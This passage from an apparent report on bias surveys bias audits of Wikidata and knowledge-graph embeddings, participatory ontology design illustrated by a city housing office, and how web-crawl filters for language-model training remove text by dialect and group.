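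Comparing a knowledge graph with real gender figures for specific professions helps separate gaps its editors create from gaps that already exist in the world. Zhang and Terveen (2021), in *Quantifying the Gap*, found that less than 22 percent of Wikidata's entries on people were about women. They then looked at a set of professions for which they could obtain real gender figures, and found that Wikidata included men and women at similar rates, with entries of similar quality. This is good evidence that editors were not passing over women in those professions, but it doesn't explain why some professions produce so many entries and others so few.

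Another option is to count only people notable enough to deserve an entry, but editors apply the test of notability unevenly. Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi, in *"Too Soon" to Count?*, studied academics' Wikipedia pages that editors had nominated for deletion, and report that editors are less likely to consider someone notable if that person is not a white man. Using notable people as the baseline would therefore mean judging editors partly by their own past decisions.

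An auditor can also compare the graph with what its users look for. Ripoll and colleagues describe work by Abián and colleagues, who found that users' behaviour could explain some gaps in coverage, including the one between men and women. The gap between citizens of richer and poorer countries was larger than users' needs would suggest, so editors could start there. This comparison can understate the needs of people whom the graph has never served well, because they may have stopped searching it.

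The right choice depends on how the auditor plans to use the result. The housing office should compare its records with all the city's tenants, including those without contracts, because the chatbot will have to answer them too.

### Guessing missing facts

Developers often fill gaps by link prediction, in which a program scores possible triples and proposes the likeliest ones. Most such programs use embeddings, which represent each entity and relation as a vector. A simple method called TransE adjusts these vectors until, for a true triple with head *h*, relation *r* and tail *t*,

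$$h + r \approx t$$

The vector for Marie Curie plus the vector for "born in" should be close to the vector for Warsaw. If a person's birthplace is missing, the program adds that person's vector to the "born in" vector and looks for the nearest place.

A person's vector reflects everything the graph records about them, including their gender, which can therefore affect a guess about their job. Bourli and Pitoura examined a TransE embedding of Wikidata for analogies between men's and women's occupations. The strongest was "woman is to fashion model as man is to businessperson". They also showed that the embedding exaggerated imbalances already in the graph. No other study in Kraft and Usbeck's review had compared an embedding with its graph in this way.

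In *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata*, Das, Soni and colleagues (2025) tested link prediction on 21 regions with a method they call AuditLP. They chose occupations held by at least two men and two women in a region, hid the occupation for half the people who had it, and trained embeddings on the remaining data. A second program then predicted whether each person had the occupation. They tested four embedding methods (TransE, DistMult, CompGCN and GeKC), comparing men with women, and people aged 19 to 45 with people aged 60 to 90.

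The differences were modest on average. With GeKC, the program recovered the hidden occupation for 90 percent of the men and 81 percent of the women who had it. With TransE the figures were 90 and 86 percent, and with CompGCN there was no difference. Individual occupations varied more. Das, Soni and colleagues call an occupation male-biased if the program recovers it more often for men, or if it recovers it equally often for both sexes but wrongly assigns it to men more often. In France, Germany and Spain, the male-biased occupations included engineer, doctor, professor and economist, and the female-biased ones included blogger and alpine skier. Boxer and police officer were young-biased in most regions, and computer scientist was old-biased. For a rare occupation, the gender label may be based on one or two women.

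Das, Soni and colleagues then counted the biased and neutral occupations in each region and grouped regions with similar counts. With all four methods, the groups roughly matched the division between the richer Global North and the poorer Global South. The amount of data may explain much of this pattern, which they regard as universal, because a region with more recorded occupations has larger counts whatever its culture. For gender, two of the methods put New Zealand, which is rich but small, in the same group as Nigeria and India. They also suggest that the results reflect which jobs women and men tend to do in each half of the world, which goes too far because a recovery rate measures how well a program finds women in a job, not how many women have it.

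Which occupations appear biased can depend entirely on the embedding method. *Diversity matters* (Das, Guda and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of 13 regions, ranked occupations by how strongly two methods, TransE and ComplEx, associated them with men. For France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, the two top-20 lists had no occupation in common. An auditor who used only one method would report a list of biased occupations that an auditor using the other could not reproduce.

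Attempts to repair embeddings have had mixed results. Radstok and colleagues added women to the training data to balance the most common occupations. The program then predicted more women, but its predictions matched the actual proportions less well. Bourli and Pitoura subtracted the gender component from the occupation vectors, which reduced bias by their own measure but also reduced accuracy somewhat. Critics of the same technique in text processing found that it hides bias from the measure while leaving much of it in place. Arduini and colleagues did better with a filter that reduced a program's ability to guess gender almost to chance without making occupations harder to predict.

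Repairing a graph cannot prevent every wrong inference drawn from it. A graph in which every US president is a man is accurate, but a program that infers from it that a woman cannot be president is wrong about the law. Kraft and Usbeck conclude that knowledge graphs may be used to record historical facts but not to infer people's attributes. The housing office could follow this rule by looking up a landlord's recorded complaints and never letting software guess who will be a difficult tenant.

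### Adding Wikidata to language models

Developers add facts from knowledge graphs to language models mainly to reduce false statements, and some have suggested that this might also reduce bias. Kraft and Soulier tested this on RoBERTa, an older language model, and on KEPLER and CoLAKE, which other researchers had built from RoBERTa using Wikidata. KEPLER learns vectors for entities alongside its ordinary text training, and CoLAKE trains on text with small pieces of the Wikidata graph attached.

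All three models went through the same four tests. SEAT measures how strongly a model associates groups with stereotyped attributes. CrowS-Pairs counts how often a model rates a stereotyped sentence as likelier than its counterpart. StereoSet makes a similar comparison and also checks that the model avoids nonsense. In the last test, the models completed sentences about real people, such as one about where somebody was born.

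| Test | Ideal score | RoBERTa | KEPLER | CoLAKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT, average | 0 | 0.458 | 0.684 | 0.334 |
| CrowS-Pairs, average | 50 | 58.65 | 58.17 | 58.50 |
| StereoSet, overall | 100 | 67.11 | 65.50 | 66.45 |
| Correct facts about women | 100% | 12.71% | 13.08% | 13.76% |
| Correct facts about men | 100% | 19.36% | 18.81% | 21.01% |

Scores on two of the three stereotype tests barely changed. On the third, SEAT, the gender score fell from 0.940 for RoBERTa to 0.329 for CoLAKE, while the religion score rose from 0.127 to 0.890 for KEPLER. The gap between men and women in correct facts was 6.7 points for RoBERTa, 5.7 for KEPLER and 7.3 for CoLAKE.

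This evidence shows that adding facts from a graph does not automatically remove bias, but it shows little more. The added facts hardly improved the models' knowledge, so a large effect on bias would have been surprising. On the full set of Wikidata facts from which the last test came, accuracy rose from 22.0 percent to only 23.8 percent for KEPLER and 24.2 percent for CoLAKE. Kraft and Soulier acknowledge that they tested few models and no recent ones, and they call for tests of systems that look facts up while answering, as Wikimedia Deutschland's new service allows. Such a system might well close the gap for women who have good entries, but it could not help women who have none. Standard tests may not expose this problem, since several popular question-answering tests also favour men and Western subjects, as Kraft (2025) found in *On Knowledge in AI*.

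Kraft and Soulier's larger argument is philosophical and doesn't depend on these scores. They think AI engineers tend to treat knowledge as a "view from nowhere", equally true whoever supplies it. Alison Adam had made the same criticism of Cyc, an early database of common sense that could hold only one view of the world at a time, chosen by its developers. A 2023 survey found that 13 percent of active editors on Wikimedia's projects, which include Wikidata, were women and that 82 percent had some education beyond school. Editors' interests and blind spots affect what the graph contains. Kraft and Soulier argue that once a developer calls the contents "knowledge", users trust them more than ordinary web text and stop asking who wrote them.

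The philosopher Miranda Fricker argues that people suffer an injustice when their society has no concept for what happens to them. Her example is sexual harassment before the term existed. An ontology can cause the same kind of injustice when it lacks a category for an experience, because editors then cannot record that experience.

### Whether explicit facts are easier to correct

Still, one can argue that a biased graph is better than a biased language model because people can read it. Kraft and Soulier themselves describe knowledge graphs as transparent and readable. Kronk's entire audit took about eight minutes on a desktop computer, and nobody can count the women in a language model's parameters that way. Anyone who finds a false triple in Wikidata can correct it and cite a source, and every program that looks up the fact afterwards will get the new version. Part of Adam's criticism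 of Cyc also doesn't apply to Wikidata, which can hold conflicting claims side by side.

This argument holds for errors that somebody can see, but it is weaker for omissions, such as the midwife whom no website mentions, because there is no triple to correct. Corrections also spread more slowly than assumed. Good embeddings are expensive to train, so developers reuse old ones, and predictions made from these may still be affected by a mistake that an editor fixed last year.

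Some editors' corrections are also less likely to last than others'. Kraft and Soulier cite research showing that other editors are more likely to undo women's contributions, especially those of new women editors, and that some women and LGBTQ editors have received death threats. Editing campaigns and ontology workshops try to change who makes corrections. Without them, the people most likely to notice that an entry is wrong may be less able than others to get it changed.

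## Building a knowledge graph with the people it describes

If the housing office finds too little about tenants in the existing graphs, it could build its own with the people the graph will describe. This usually starts with a list of competency questions, which are questions in ordinary language that the finished graph must be able to answer. The list determines the graph's categories, data and tests, so tenants who join after the list is finished have little influence over them.

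### From questions to categories

The office could collect questions from tenants' meetings, its telephone logs and landlords. Tenants might ask who has to fix the lift, or whether anyone else in their building has reported damp. A landlord might ask which complaints date from before he bought the house.

An ontology engineer turns such questions into a structure that software can use by identifying the kinds of things they involve and the relations between them. The lift question requires buildings, lifts and a relation for responsibility. "Landlord" is too crude for that relation, because many owners pay a managing agent to handle repairs. The landlord's question requires dates of ownership.

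Tenants should then try the draft categories on real cases before anyone loads the data. They might sort 20 old complaints into the categories and note which ones fit badly. Suppose a woman who rents a sofa without a contract has to be either a "tenant" or an "unauthorised occupant". If she can only comment, the engineer may keep "unauthorised occupant" because it matches the city's legal forms, but if she can reject it, the engineer has to find another label, such as "occupant without a written contract".

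Next, the office fills the graph and stores a source with each statement. It also needs a way for people to request corrections, with a named person who receives objections, a deadline for answering them and a public record of refusals. People who never use the chatbot must also be able to reach that person. After each correction, software can rerun the competency questions to check that the graph still answers them.

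Who writes the questions makes a large difference. In *A Comparative Study of Competency Question Elicitation Methods from Ontology Requirements*, Alharbi, Tamma and colleagues (2025) gave two experienced ontology engineers and two language models the same short story about a music archivist and a museum curator. Another engineer filled in standard question templates. Three engineers then accepted or rejected each of the 204 questions without knowing how it was produced.

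| Author of the questions | Questions | Accepted by a majority | Rated as meeting an unstated need |
|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | 44 | 91% | 18.2% |
| Second engineer | 54 | 98% | 27.8% |
| Engineer using templates | 38 | 50% | 13.5% |
| GPT 4.1 | 26 | 85% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42 | 67% | 4.8% |

The last column covers needs that the story only implies. Gemini did the rating for that column, so those figures are less reliable than the others. Both models are also old, and they worked from a bare prompt that didn't define a competency question.

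The comparison between the two engineers is less likely to become outdated. They had similar experience and read the same story, but only about 15 percent of their questions had a close match in the other's list. A tenant and a landlord would probably overlap even less. The judges were also engineers, not archivists or curators, so "accepted" means that engineers found a question useful for building an ontology.

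Stakeholders may also want to prevent the graph from answering certain questions. For example, some landlords would like to know which tenants have complained more than three times, and this question is easy to model. Deleting it from the list achieves little, because anyone who can query the graph can still count complaints by name. If tenants object, the office has to leave the complainant's identity out of the graph.

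### Storing a disagreement

Some disputes concern the facts themselves. In law, Northern Ireland's second city is Londonderry, the name that most unionists use. Most nationalists call it Derry, and so does the local council. A graph that allows one name per city might contain this:

```
city | name | Londonderry
```

A query for the city's name returns "Londonderry", with no hint that many residents call it something else. An editor could instead enter two attributed statements:

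```
city | name | Londonderry | used by: UK law        | source: city charter    | rank: normal
city | name | Derry       | used by: local council | source: council website | rank: normal
```

This is a simplified version of how Wikidata works. "Used by" is a qualifier, a detail that explains or limits a statement. The rank can be preferred, normal or deprecated. A full query returns every statement with its details, but programs can also send a shorter query that returns only the best-ranked values, without qualifiers or sources. Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikimedia's developers track their work, calls these values "truthy". The short answer depends entirely on the ranks:

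| Ranks | Short query returns | Full query returns |
|---|---|---|
| Both normal | Londonderry and Derry | Both names, with who uses each |
| Londonderry preferred, Derry normal | Londonderry | Both names, with who uses each |
| Derry preferred, Londonderry normal | Derry | Both names, with who uses each |
| Londonderry normal, Derry deprecated | Londonderry | Both names, with Derry marked as an error |

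An editor can therefore hide a name from most people without deleting it. Leaving both at normal rank seems fairest here, though the chatbot's developer then has to decide how to print two names. Editors who give one name preferred rank can record why, using a qualifier that *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026) lists for this purpose.

Wikidata's ranks work well when experts have changed their minds. *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata Cultural Heritage records*, by Di Pasquale, Pasqual and colleagues, describes a painting, *Madonna with the Blue Diadem*, that scholars once attributed to Raphael and now attribute to Gianfrancesco Penni. Wikidata keeps both attributions but marks the one to Penni as preferred, so a short query returns only him. Qualifiers are less safe because a short query can drop them. Wikidata records a painting by Giacomo Balla as "possibly" part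 of a triptych, but the statement has normal rank, so a short query returns it as fact.

Wikidata editors seldom record disagreement. Di Pasquale and colleagues found debates over attribution for only 0.4 percent of Wikidata's visual artworks, compared with 8.5 percent in RKD, a catalogue of Dutch art. Part of the difference may be that RKD deliberately collects contested attributions. But Wikidata also makes disagreement confusing to record. Two of its qualifiers for uncertainty have 96 and 83 recommended values, and many of the terms editors use overlap, such as "hypothesis" and "hypothetically".

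When two groups disagree about many things at once, they can keep separate named graphs. A named graph is a set of triples with its own identifier, which in effect adds a fourth part to each triple:

```
damp in flat 12 | caused by | broken gutter           | tenants' graph
damp in flat 12 | caused by | laundry drying indoors  | landlords' graph
```

A query can search one graph, or search both and report where each answer came from. If software merges the graphs and drops the identifiers, the result lists two causes of damp for the flat without recording who gave each one. Somebody also has to choose which graph a query searches by default, and that choice matters as much as a preferred rank. Separate graphs can still have unequal influence on a program that learns from both. In *Trust and Accountability in Knowledge Graph-Based AI for Self Determination* (Domingue, Ibáñez and colleagues,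 2025), a report on a research seminar, Michael Cochez warns that a large and possibly biased graph can overshadow smaller, more specific ones.

VAST, a research project on European values, designed its whole graph to hold conflicting interpretations. *A Knowledge Graph of Values across Space and Time* (Ruskov, Dagioglou and colleagues, 2023) describes how museum visitors, theatre audiences and school pupils report which values they see in Greek tragedies, early scientific works and fairy tales. The graph links each view to the activity that produced it, with its date and place, and to details of the participant or group, such as age and nationality. If one pupil sees courage in Antigone and another sees disobedience, the graph keeps both as interpretations rather than facts about the play. Links between values, such as "is in conflict with", also belong to a particular time and place.

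The public has less influence over VAST's vocabulary. Experts wrote the core list of terms, beginning with the values of the European Union, and designed the categories. Other participants contribute in short sessions through questionnaires, mind maps and games, including one in which they play Little Red Riding Hood. Their mind maps can add new terms, but a free-text answer becomes a statement in the graph only if software can match it to something already there. Otherwise the project stores it as a document for later study. If a pupil draws a line between two words in a mind map without labelling it, the project records it as "shows features of", whatever the pupil meant. The paper describes the design but doesn't test whether participants recognise their own views in the result.

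### When a language model drafts the graph

Workshops and votes take time, so engineers have tried giving more of the work to language models. In *From human experts to machines*, Kommineni, König-Ries and Samuel (2024) involved experts only minimally in building a graph of how biodiversity researchers use deep learning, the technique behind language models and image recognition. ChatGPT-3.5 drafted competency questions, which two experts checked and extended to make 40. Another model, Mixtral 8x7B, then derived an ontology with 45 categories, used five scientific papers to answer the questions, and turned the answers into a graph. An earlier attempt to do everything in one step had produced almost nothing usable.

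In the best versions, 142 of the 203 entries, or 70 percent, matched the answers the model had extracted. The best result for each paper ranged from 24 to 92 percent. This check compared the graph with the model's own answers rather than with the papers, so it does not establish whether the entries are correct. Where the model found nothing, it sometimes created an entry labelled "Not Specified". Changing the order of the material in the prompt also changed the graph. Kommineni and colleagues recommend that people evaluate such graphs.

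Current models would surely make fewer of these mistakes. But the subject was also easy, since few people would object to how a graph classifies an audio spectrogram. *OntoKG* (2026) describes a system in which a language model designs the categories. The model examines entity types that have no category, proposes where they belong and edits the files that define the ontology. Other software checks every identifier the model uses against the graph. This catches invented identifiers, but it would accept "unauthorised occupant" if the graph already contained it.

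*IDEA2* (Watkiss-Leek, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method in which a model drafts competency questions, experts accept or reject them with comments, and the model rewrites the rejected ones. Four Unilever experts used it on a standard for laboratory data. They accepted 98 of 103 questions in the first round and 102 by the end of the third. In a second test, the model rewrote 23 questions about a museum collection that an earlier panel had rejected, and three heritage experts accepted 22 of them within two rounds.

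The Unilever experts took only 23 minutes on average for the first 103 questions, and 93 percent of all their votes were to accept. Any two of them agreed about 90 percent of the time, but their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.18, compared with 0.84 for the heritage experts. Alpha is often low when nearly all votes are the same, so the low score doesn't prove that the experts were careless, but it does make their agreement weak evidence that the questions were good. Watkiss-Leek and colleagues warn that reviewers may tire on projects with more than 100 questions, and that majority voting can lose important minority views.

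With this method, tenants would also have no suitable ground for rejecting a question that they think the graph should never be able to answer. The only grounds are that a question doesn't follow from the source material, is too technical, is badly worded or ignores earlier feedback. The model will keep offering a tenant new wordings of a question she doesn't want the graph to answer at all.

In all three studies with human reviewers, the reviewers were engineers or subject experts. None involved people whom the graph would describe. That leaves much of the responsibility for finding bias with the engineers, who may not think to look for it. Koutsiana, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Prompting*, observed a four-day hackathon in August 2023, where 39 participants, most of them PhD students, tried using language models to build graphs. When interviewers later asked 14 of them about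 safety, most were unsure what it meant, so the interviewers suggested bias as an example. "That's not my field," one replied. An organiser had told one team that biased competency questions would lead to a biased ontology, but few participants had ever dealt with bias. The group was small and drawn from European research labs, so working engineers elsewhere may be better prepared.

The researchers propose "KG cards", standard documentation that accompanies a knowledge graph, modelled on the cards that developers already publish for datasets and models. There are six:

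- provenance, for where the data came from;
- construction, for how the graph is structured;
- knowledge, for the subjects and languages it covers;
- completeness, for its size and the links between its entries;
- safety, for checks on bias and fairness;
- licensing, for who may reuse it.

The study doesn't test whether the cards change what engineers do. No card focuses on who took part, so the housing office should add one that lists the groups it consulted and the categories those groups rejected.

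### Who controls the data afterwards

Tenants may help design every category and still have no control over who uses the data. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance addressed this problem for Indigenous peoples in 2019 with the CARE principles, which *IKTRACE* (2026) lists as collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. According to *In Consideration of Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2023), they build on the FAIR principles, which ask researchers to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE also requires that the community benefit from the reuse and have authority over it. In a knowledge graph, the community might use that authority to decide whether to include the location of a burial ground.

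Local Contexts, an organisation that works with Indigenous communities, provides labels that a community can attach to records to state its own rules. A community might use one to say that a song belongs to a certain season, that only women should hear it or that nobody should use it commercially. The labels are not licences and aren't legally binding by themselves.

This conflicts directly with open licensing. Wikidata publishes its data under CC0, which waives the publisher's rights, and *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021) notes that anyone can therefore reuse the data. An editor could add a community's label as a qualifier, but a company could lawfully ignore it, and a short query would leave it out of the results anyway. A community also cannot withdraw a fact once others have copied it.

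A community can keep sensitive facts in its own graph, with its own rules for access, and publish the rest, but software that relies on Wikidata will then have less information about the community. *It's how you do things that matters* (2024) describes the same tension over language data. Communities want to control this data, but it could also support technology that helps revive their languages. A community can reasonably decide differently for different facts. For example, it might publish its word for "river" but keep a ceremonial song private. Its members may also disagree about who has the authority to decide, and the principles do not settle that.

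*Trust, Accountability, and Autonomy in Knowledge Graph-based AI for Self-determination* (Ibáñez, Kirrane and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar arrangement for health. Patients would keep personal graphs of their symptoms and treatments, and share chosen parts with a community that combines them. Companies that wanted to train models on the combined graph would have to negotiate with that community. This would give patients more bargaining power than they have alone, but the proposal is a research agenda, not a working system.

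Work on under-resourced languages, which have little digital text or software, offers a more practical way to begin. netidee's *Multilingual Awareness in Knowledge Graphs* (2025), a post about a workshop on these languages, recommends language portraits. Each speaker chooses a colour for every language they know, colours in the outline of a body and explains the choices. Someone might colour the hands for Quechua, which she speaks while farming, and the head for Spanish, which she learned at school. The engineer would then know to start the Quechua vocabulary with farming terms. Portraits could suit people who find it strange to write formal questions for a database, but the post gives no example of a portrait changing a graph.

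Elwin Huaman, who wrote the post, leads QICHWABASE, a knowledge graph meant to help harmonise the language and knowledge of Quechua communities. Harmonising a language makes it easier for software to handle, but can push out regional forms. Attributed statements would help here too, because the graph could store each form with the region that uses it.

### Editing campaigns and the price of agreement

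Volunteers can also improve a graph that already exists. The best-known campaign is Women in Red, named after the red links Wikipedia uses for articles that don't exist yet. Since 2015, its members have written articles about women who had none, and women's share of the biographies on English Wikipedia has risen from roughly 15 percent to roughly 20. The campaign very probably caused some of that rise, but we can't tell how much from the rise alone, because other editors also wrote about women. A better test would compare women on the campaign's lists with similar women who were not on them.

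New Wikipedia articles normally get Wikidata entries, so such campaigns also add people to the graph. They cannot add a midwife whom no newspaper or website has mentioned, because Wikipedia requires published sources. They also leave the ontology unchanged, and changing it requires persuading other editors.

Building a knowledge graph collaboratively can be slow. In *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction*, Koutsiana, Yadav and colleagues (2023) sampled 69 discussions from the three Wikidata channels where they most expected disagreement. They classed 21 as controversial, and 62 percent of those closed without consensus. One dispute, over whether the volunteer-run site Find a Grave is a good enough source for a date of death, lasted six months and ran to 73 posts by 17 editors. The discussions were mostly polite, with few vandals.

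Creating a property often took only a couple of votes, but deleting one took much longer. This works against the people a graph describes, who are likely to find out about a property only after it has been applied to them. They are also at a disadvantage in the disputes themselves, because a third of the arguments were counterexamples drawn from similar cases, policies and existing practice, which a newcomer is unlikely to know. About a quarter of the participants made one or two sensible posts and then left. These figures are rough because they come from only 21 discussions, which a single researcher classified.

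Research cited by Koutsiana and colleagues found that 2 percent of registered editors made 95 percent of registered editors' edits, and that about 2 percent of human editors created and described the properties. This concentration is understandable, because someone has to keep more than 10,000 properties consistent and most people don't want to. But anyone who wants to change a category has to persuade this small group or spend a lot of unpaid time joining it.

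The housing office can pay its tenants for their time, which Wikidata doesn't do for its volunteers. Some people may still have good reasons to refuse. At the seminar described by Domingue and colleagues, Irene Celino asked whether industrial workers would share their know-how with a knowledge graph, or would fear being monitored and losing their professional value. A caretaker who knows every boiler in the district might have the same fears.

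The office should also decide who may change the ontology after the workshops end, and require that person to consult the tenants first. Otherwise, a new database manager could change "occupant without a written contract" back to "unauthorised occupant" in every entry at once.

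## Selecting and filtering the text a model learns from

Tenants can reject a category in the housing office's graph, but they have no such say over the language model that will write the chatbot's answers. Its developer will have trained it largely on a web crawl, a collection of web pages that a program copies by following links. The best known is Common Crawl, which a non-profit foundation publishes for anyone to use. Much of the crawl is privacy policies, computer code and pornography, so developers filter it heavily.

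*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a typical sequence. Software first drops every page from a blocklist of 4.6 million domains. It then extracts the text of the remaining pages, guesses the language and discards whatever doesn't look like English, which removes about half of the pages. Quality rules remove 24 percent of the rest, and a last step removes another 12 percent as duplicates.

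### How a small share shrinks

None of these steps refers to a community, but a step that keeps one community's pages more often than another's changes the balance between them. Suppose that 90 of every 100 pages come from community A and 10 from community B, and that a filter keeps 60 percent of A's pages and 20 percent of B's. A has 54 pages left and B has 2, so B's share is now

$$\frac{10 \times 0.2}{90 \times 0.6 + 10 \times 0.2} = \frac{2}{56} \approx 3.6\%$$

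The developer sees only that the filter kept 56 percent of all pages. That is close to A's rate, so nothing suggests that B has lost four-fifths of its writing. A second filter with the same rates would cut B's share to 1.2 percent. (In practice the loss is usually smaller, because two filters often object to the same pages.)

Removing duplicates can have this effect too, although the audits described below tested other steps. Developers remove duplicates because repeated text wastes training time and gives extra weight to whoever copies most. But much of the online text in a small language may be a few hymns, public notices and news bulletins that many sites repost. Keeping one copy of each would remove a far larger share of that language's text than of a language whose speakers publish new text every day.

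### Guessing the language

Software is good at identifying the language of clean text and much worse with ordinary web pages. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers to label web text in 109 languages and ran eight common tools on it. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a tool misses text in a language or wrongly assigns other text to it. GlotLID, the tool with the widest coverage, scored 96.5 on professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on the web text, counting only languages it supports. For many small languages the only training text is religious, so a tool may fail to recognise them in text on other subjects.

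The real situation is probably worse, because Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing tools to find pages for the speakers to label. Pages that no tool recognised were unlikely to reach the speakers. As a result, some volunteers had very little to label.

English pages can fail the language check as well. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted what the creators said about their work and location, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. All the pages had already passed one test for English. When set to remove the lowest-scoring pages, the language-checking tool CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to drop a page associated with East Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Tools sometimes mistook names of people, products and places for another language. They also penalised pages in two languages, such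 as a shop's page in English and Chinese.

### Blocklists

Google researchers built the C4 corpus from the April 2019 crawl, leaving out every page that contained a word on a list of "bad" words. The list originally kept those words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without this filter. They estimated each page's dialect with a model trained on tweets and US census data.

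| Most likely dialect of the page | Share that the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other English | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31 percent belonged to clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters concerned medicine, law and politics. Among the identity terms tested, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear on removed pages. Dodge and colleagues read 50 such pages and found that 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were harmless. The harmless pages included discussions of same-sex marriage, but most of this small sample was the kind of page the list was supposed to catch.

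The dialect figures are uncertain. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers of African American Language check C4 pages that the same dialect model had picked out. The speakers found features of the dialect in only 23 to 45 percent of these pages, depending on the model's confidence. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42 percent therefore includes many pages that no speaker of the dialect wrote, and the share of actual speakers' writing that was removed could be higher or lower.

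Later developers also borrowed lists made for other purposes. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) takes its list of 3.7 million adult addresses from a collection that schools use to control internet access. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) extends the same collection and acknowledges that the result blocks many harmless sites, which its developers accepted in order to reduce harmful behaviour. Overblocking matters less in a school, where a pupil can ask a teacher to unblock a page, than in training data, where people won't find out that their pages were excluded.

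Blocklists also favour people whose circumstances make it easy to be polite. If a tenant posts that shit is coming up through her shower drain, a blocklist may drop her post but keep her landlord's notice about "temporary drainage issues".

### What counts as good writing

A quality classifier is a program that scores how much a page resembles text its developers consider good. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained one to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on the forum site Reddit from random web pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this classifier from its published description and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers.

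Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. With other factors held equal, a school in an entirely rural county scored about 7 points out of 100 lower than one in an entirely urban county, and doubling local house prices added 1 point. Together, these factors explained 14 percent of the variation between schools. Topic had a larger effect, with opinion pieces about the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than pieces about food.

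Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether the classifier measured quality in the ordinary sense. It gave reliable and unreliable news sources similar scores. For English exam essays, the exam question predicted the classifier's score far better than the examiner's grade did. The classifier also rated prize-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction. It seems to have learned which subjects and styles are common in the texts it was given as examples of quality, which is a poor guide to whether a text is worth learning from.

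Lucy and colleagues found the same topic preference in several classifiers. One trained on pages popular on Reddit kept 43 percent of game developers' pages when set to keep the highest-scoring tenth of all pages. When set to drop the lowest-scoring tenth, it dropped 31 percent of home inspectors' pages, which a housing chatbot could have used. Nearly all the filters favoured individuals over organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can pay editors. They found no significant link between a country's wealth and its pages' scores.

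### Filters since then

Many developers now select for "educational" text. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used corpus, a language model graded the educational value of about half a million snippets from 0 to 5, and a much smaller classifier learned to predict those grades. The corpus excludes pages that the classifier scores below 3.

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. With this classifier and two similar ones, between 5 and 7 percent of pages passed the threshold only after rewriting. The rewriting model may have changed some content too, but the effect appeared in all 26 subject areas. These filters are thus less likely to keep a conversational explanation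 of a repair than an encyclopedia entry with the same facts.

Using a model that detects dialect, Deas and colleagues estimated that African American Language made up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of the documents in ordinary training corpora, and 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu. Of 16 newer filters, 13 were more likely to remove it than to remove mainstream white English. Two of the three exceptions had used Wikipedia as an example of good text, which is surprising given how formal Wikipedia is. Developers therefore can't predict a filter's effect on a group from the texts used to train the filter, and have to test for that effect.

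Toxicity classifiers, which look for abuse instead of particular words, remove much less than blocklists. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on web pages that mention people with Wikidata entries. The C4 blocklist removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men. Three toxicity classifiers removed under 1 percent of any group's mentions, but still slightly more of women's than of men's. Part of the gap between women and men comes from pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the occupation removed most often among Western women. The method misses anyone without a Wikidata entry.

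A newer audit's results are more alarming but harder to interpret. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Among these, the C4 blocklist flagged 76.8 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender (non-transgender) people. Another filter, a list of slurs, flagged sentences mentioning transgender people slightly less often. These results don't show how often the filters flag sentences mentioning transgender people overall, because the sample left out every sentence that all four had passed.

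Two students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of the ones the filters flagged. Stranisci and colleagues had chosen many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so that figure isn't an error rate. Still, the filters made some obvious mistakes. One toxicity classifier flagged a sentence about examining warts.

Outsiders now know less about filters than they did in 2021. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had largely stopped publishing their filtering code and results. Google's report on its Gemma model, for instance, describes its filtering only in general terms. All of these audits therefore tested public filters or reconstructions, and the leading companies' own filters may be better or worse.

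### Collecting text with its speakers

Some communities have collected language data themselves or with outside researchers, under very different rules about who decides and who owns the result.

Masakhane's members, who built the translation benchmarks for 39 African languages, choose which languages and problems they work on. They have mostly published their data and models openly, so companies can use the work without asking permission.

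Aya, a project run by the research lab of the AI company Cohere, was more centralised. About 3,000 volunteers from 119 countries wrote and corrected roughly 200,000 prompts and answers in 65 languages. The lab designed the task, released the data under an open licence, and used it to fine-tune a model covering 101 languages.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, withheld 300 hours of recorded speech from companies. It collected the recordings in 2018 by asking Māori speakers to record themselves reading phrases, and used them to build speech recognition for Māori. Under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori concept of guardianship, the broadcaster is the recordings' guardian rather than their owner. Others must ask to use them, and the benefits must return to the people who the recordings came from. The licence puts into practice the authority that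 the CARE principles require, but outside researchers can't freely reuse or check the data.

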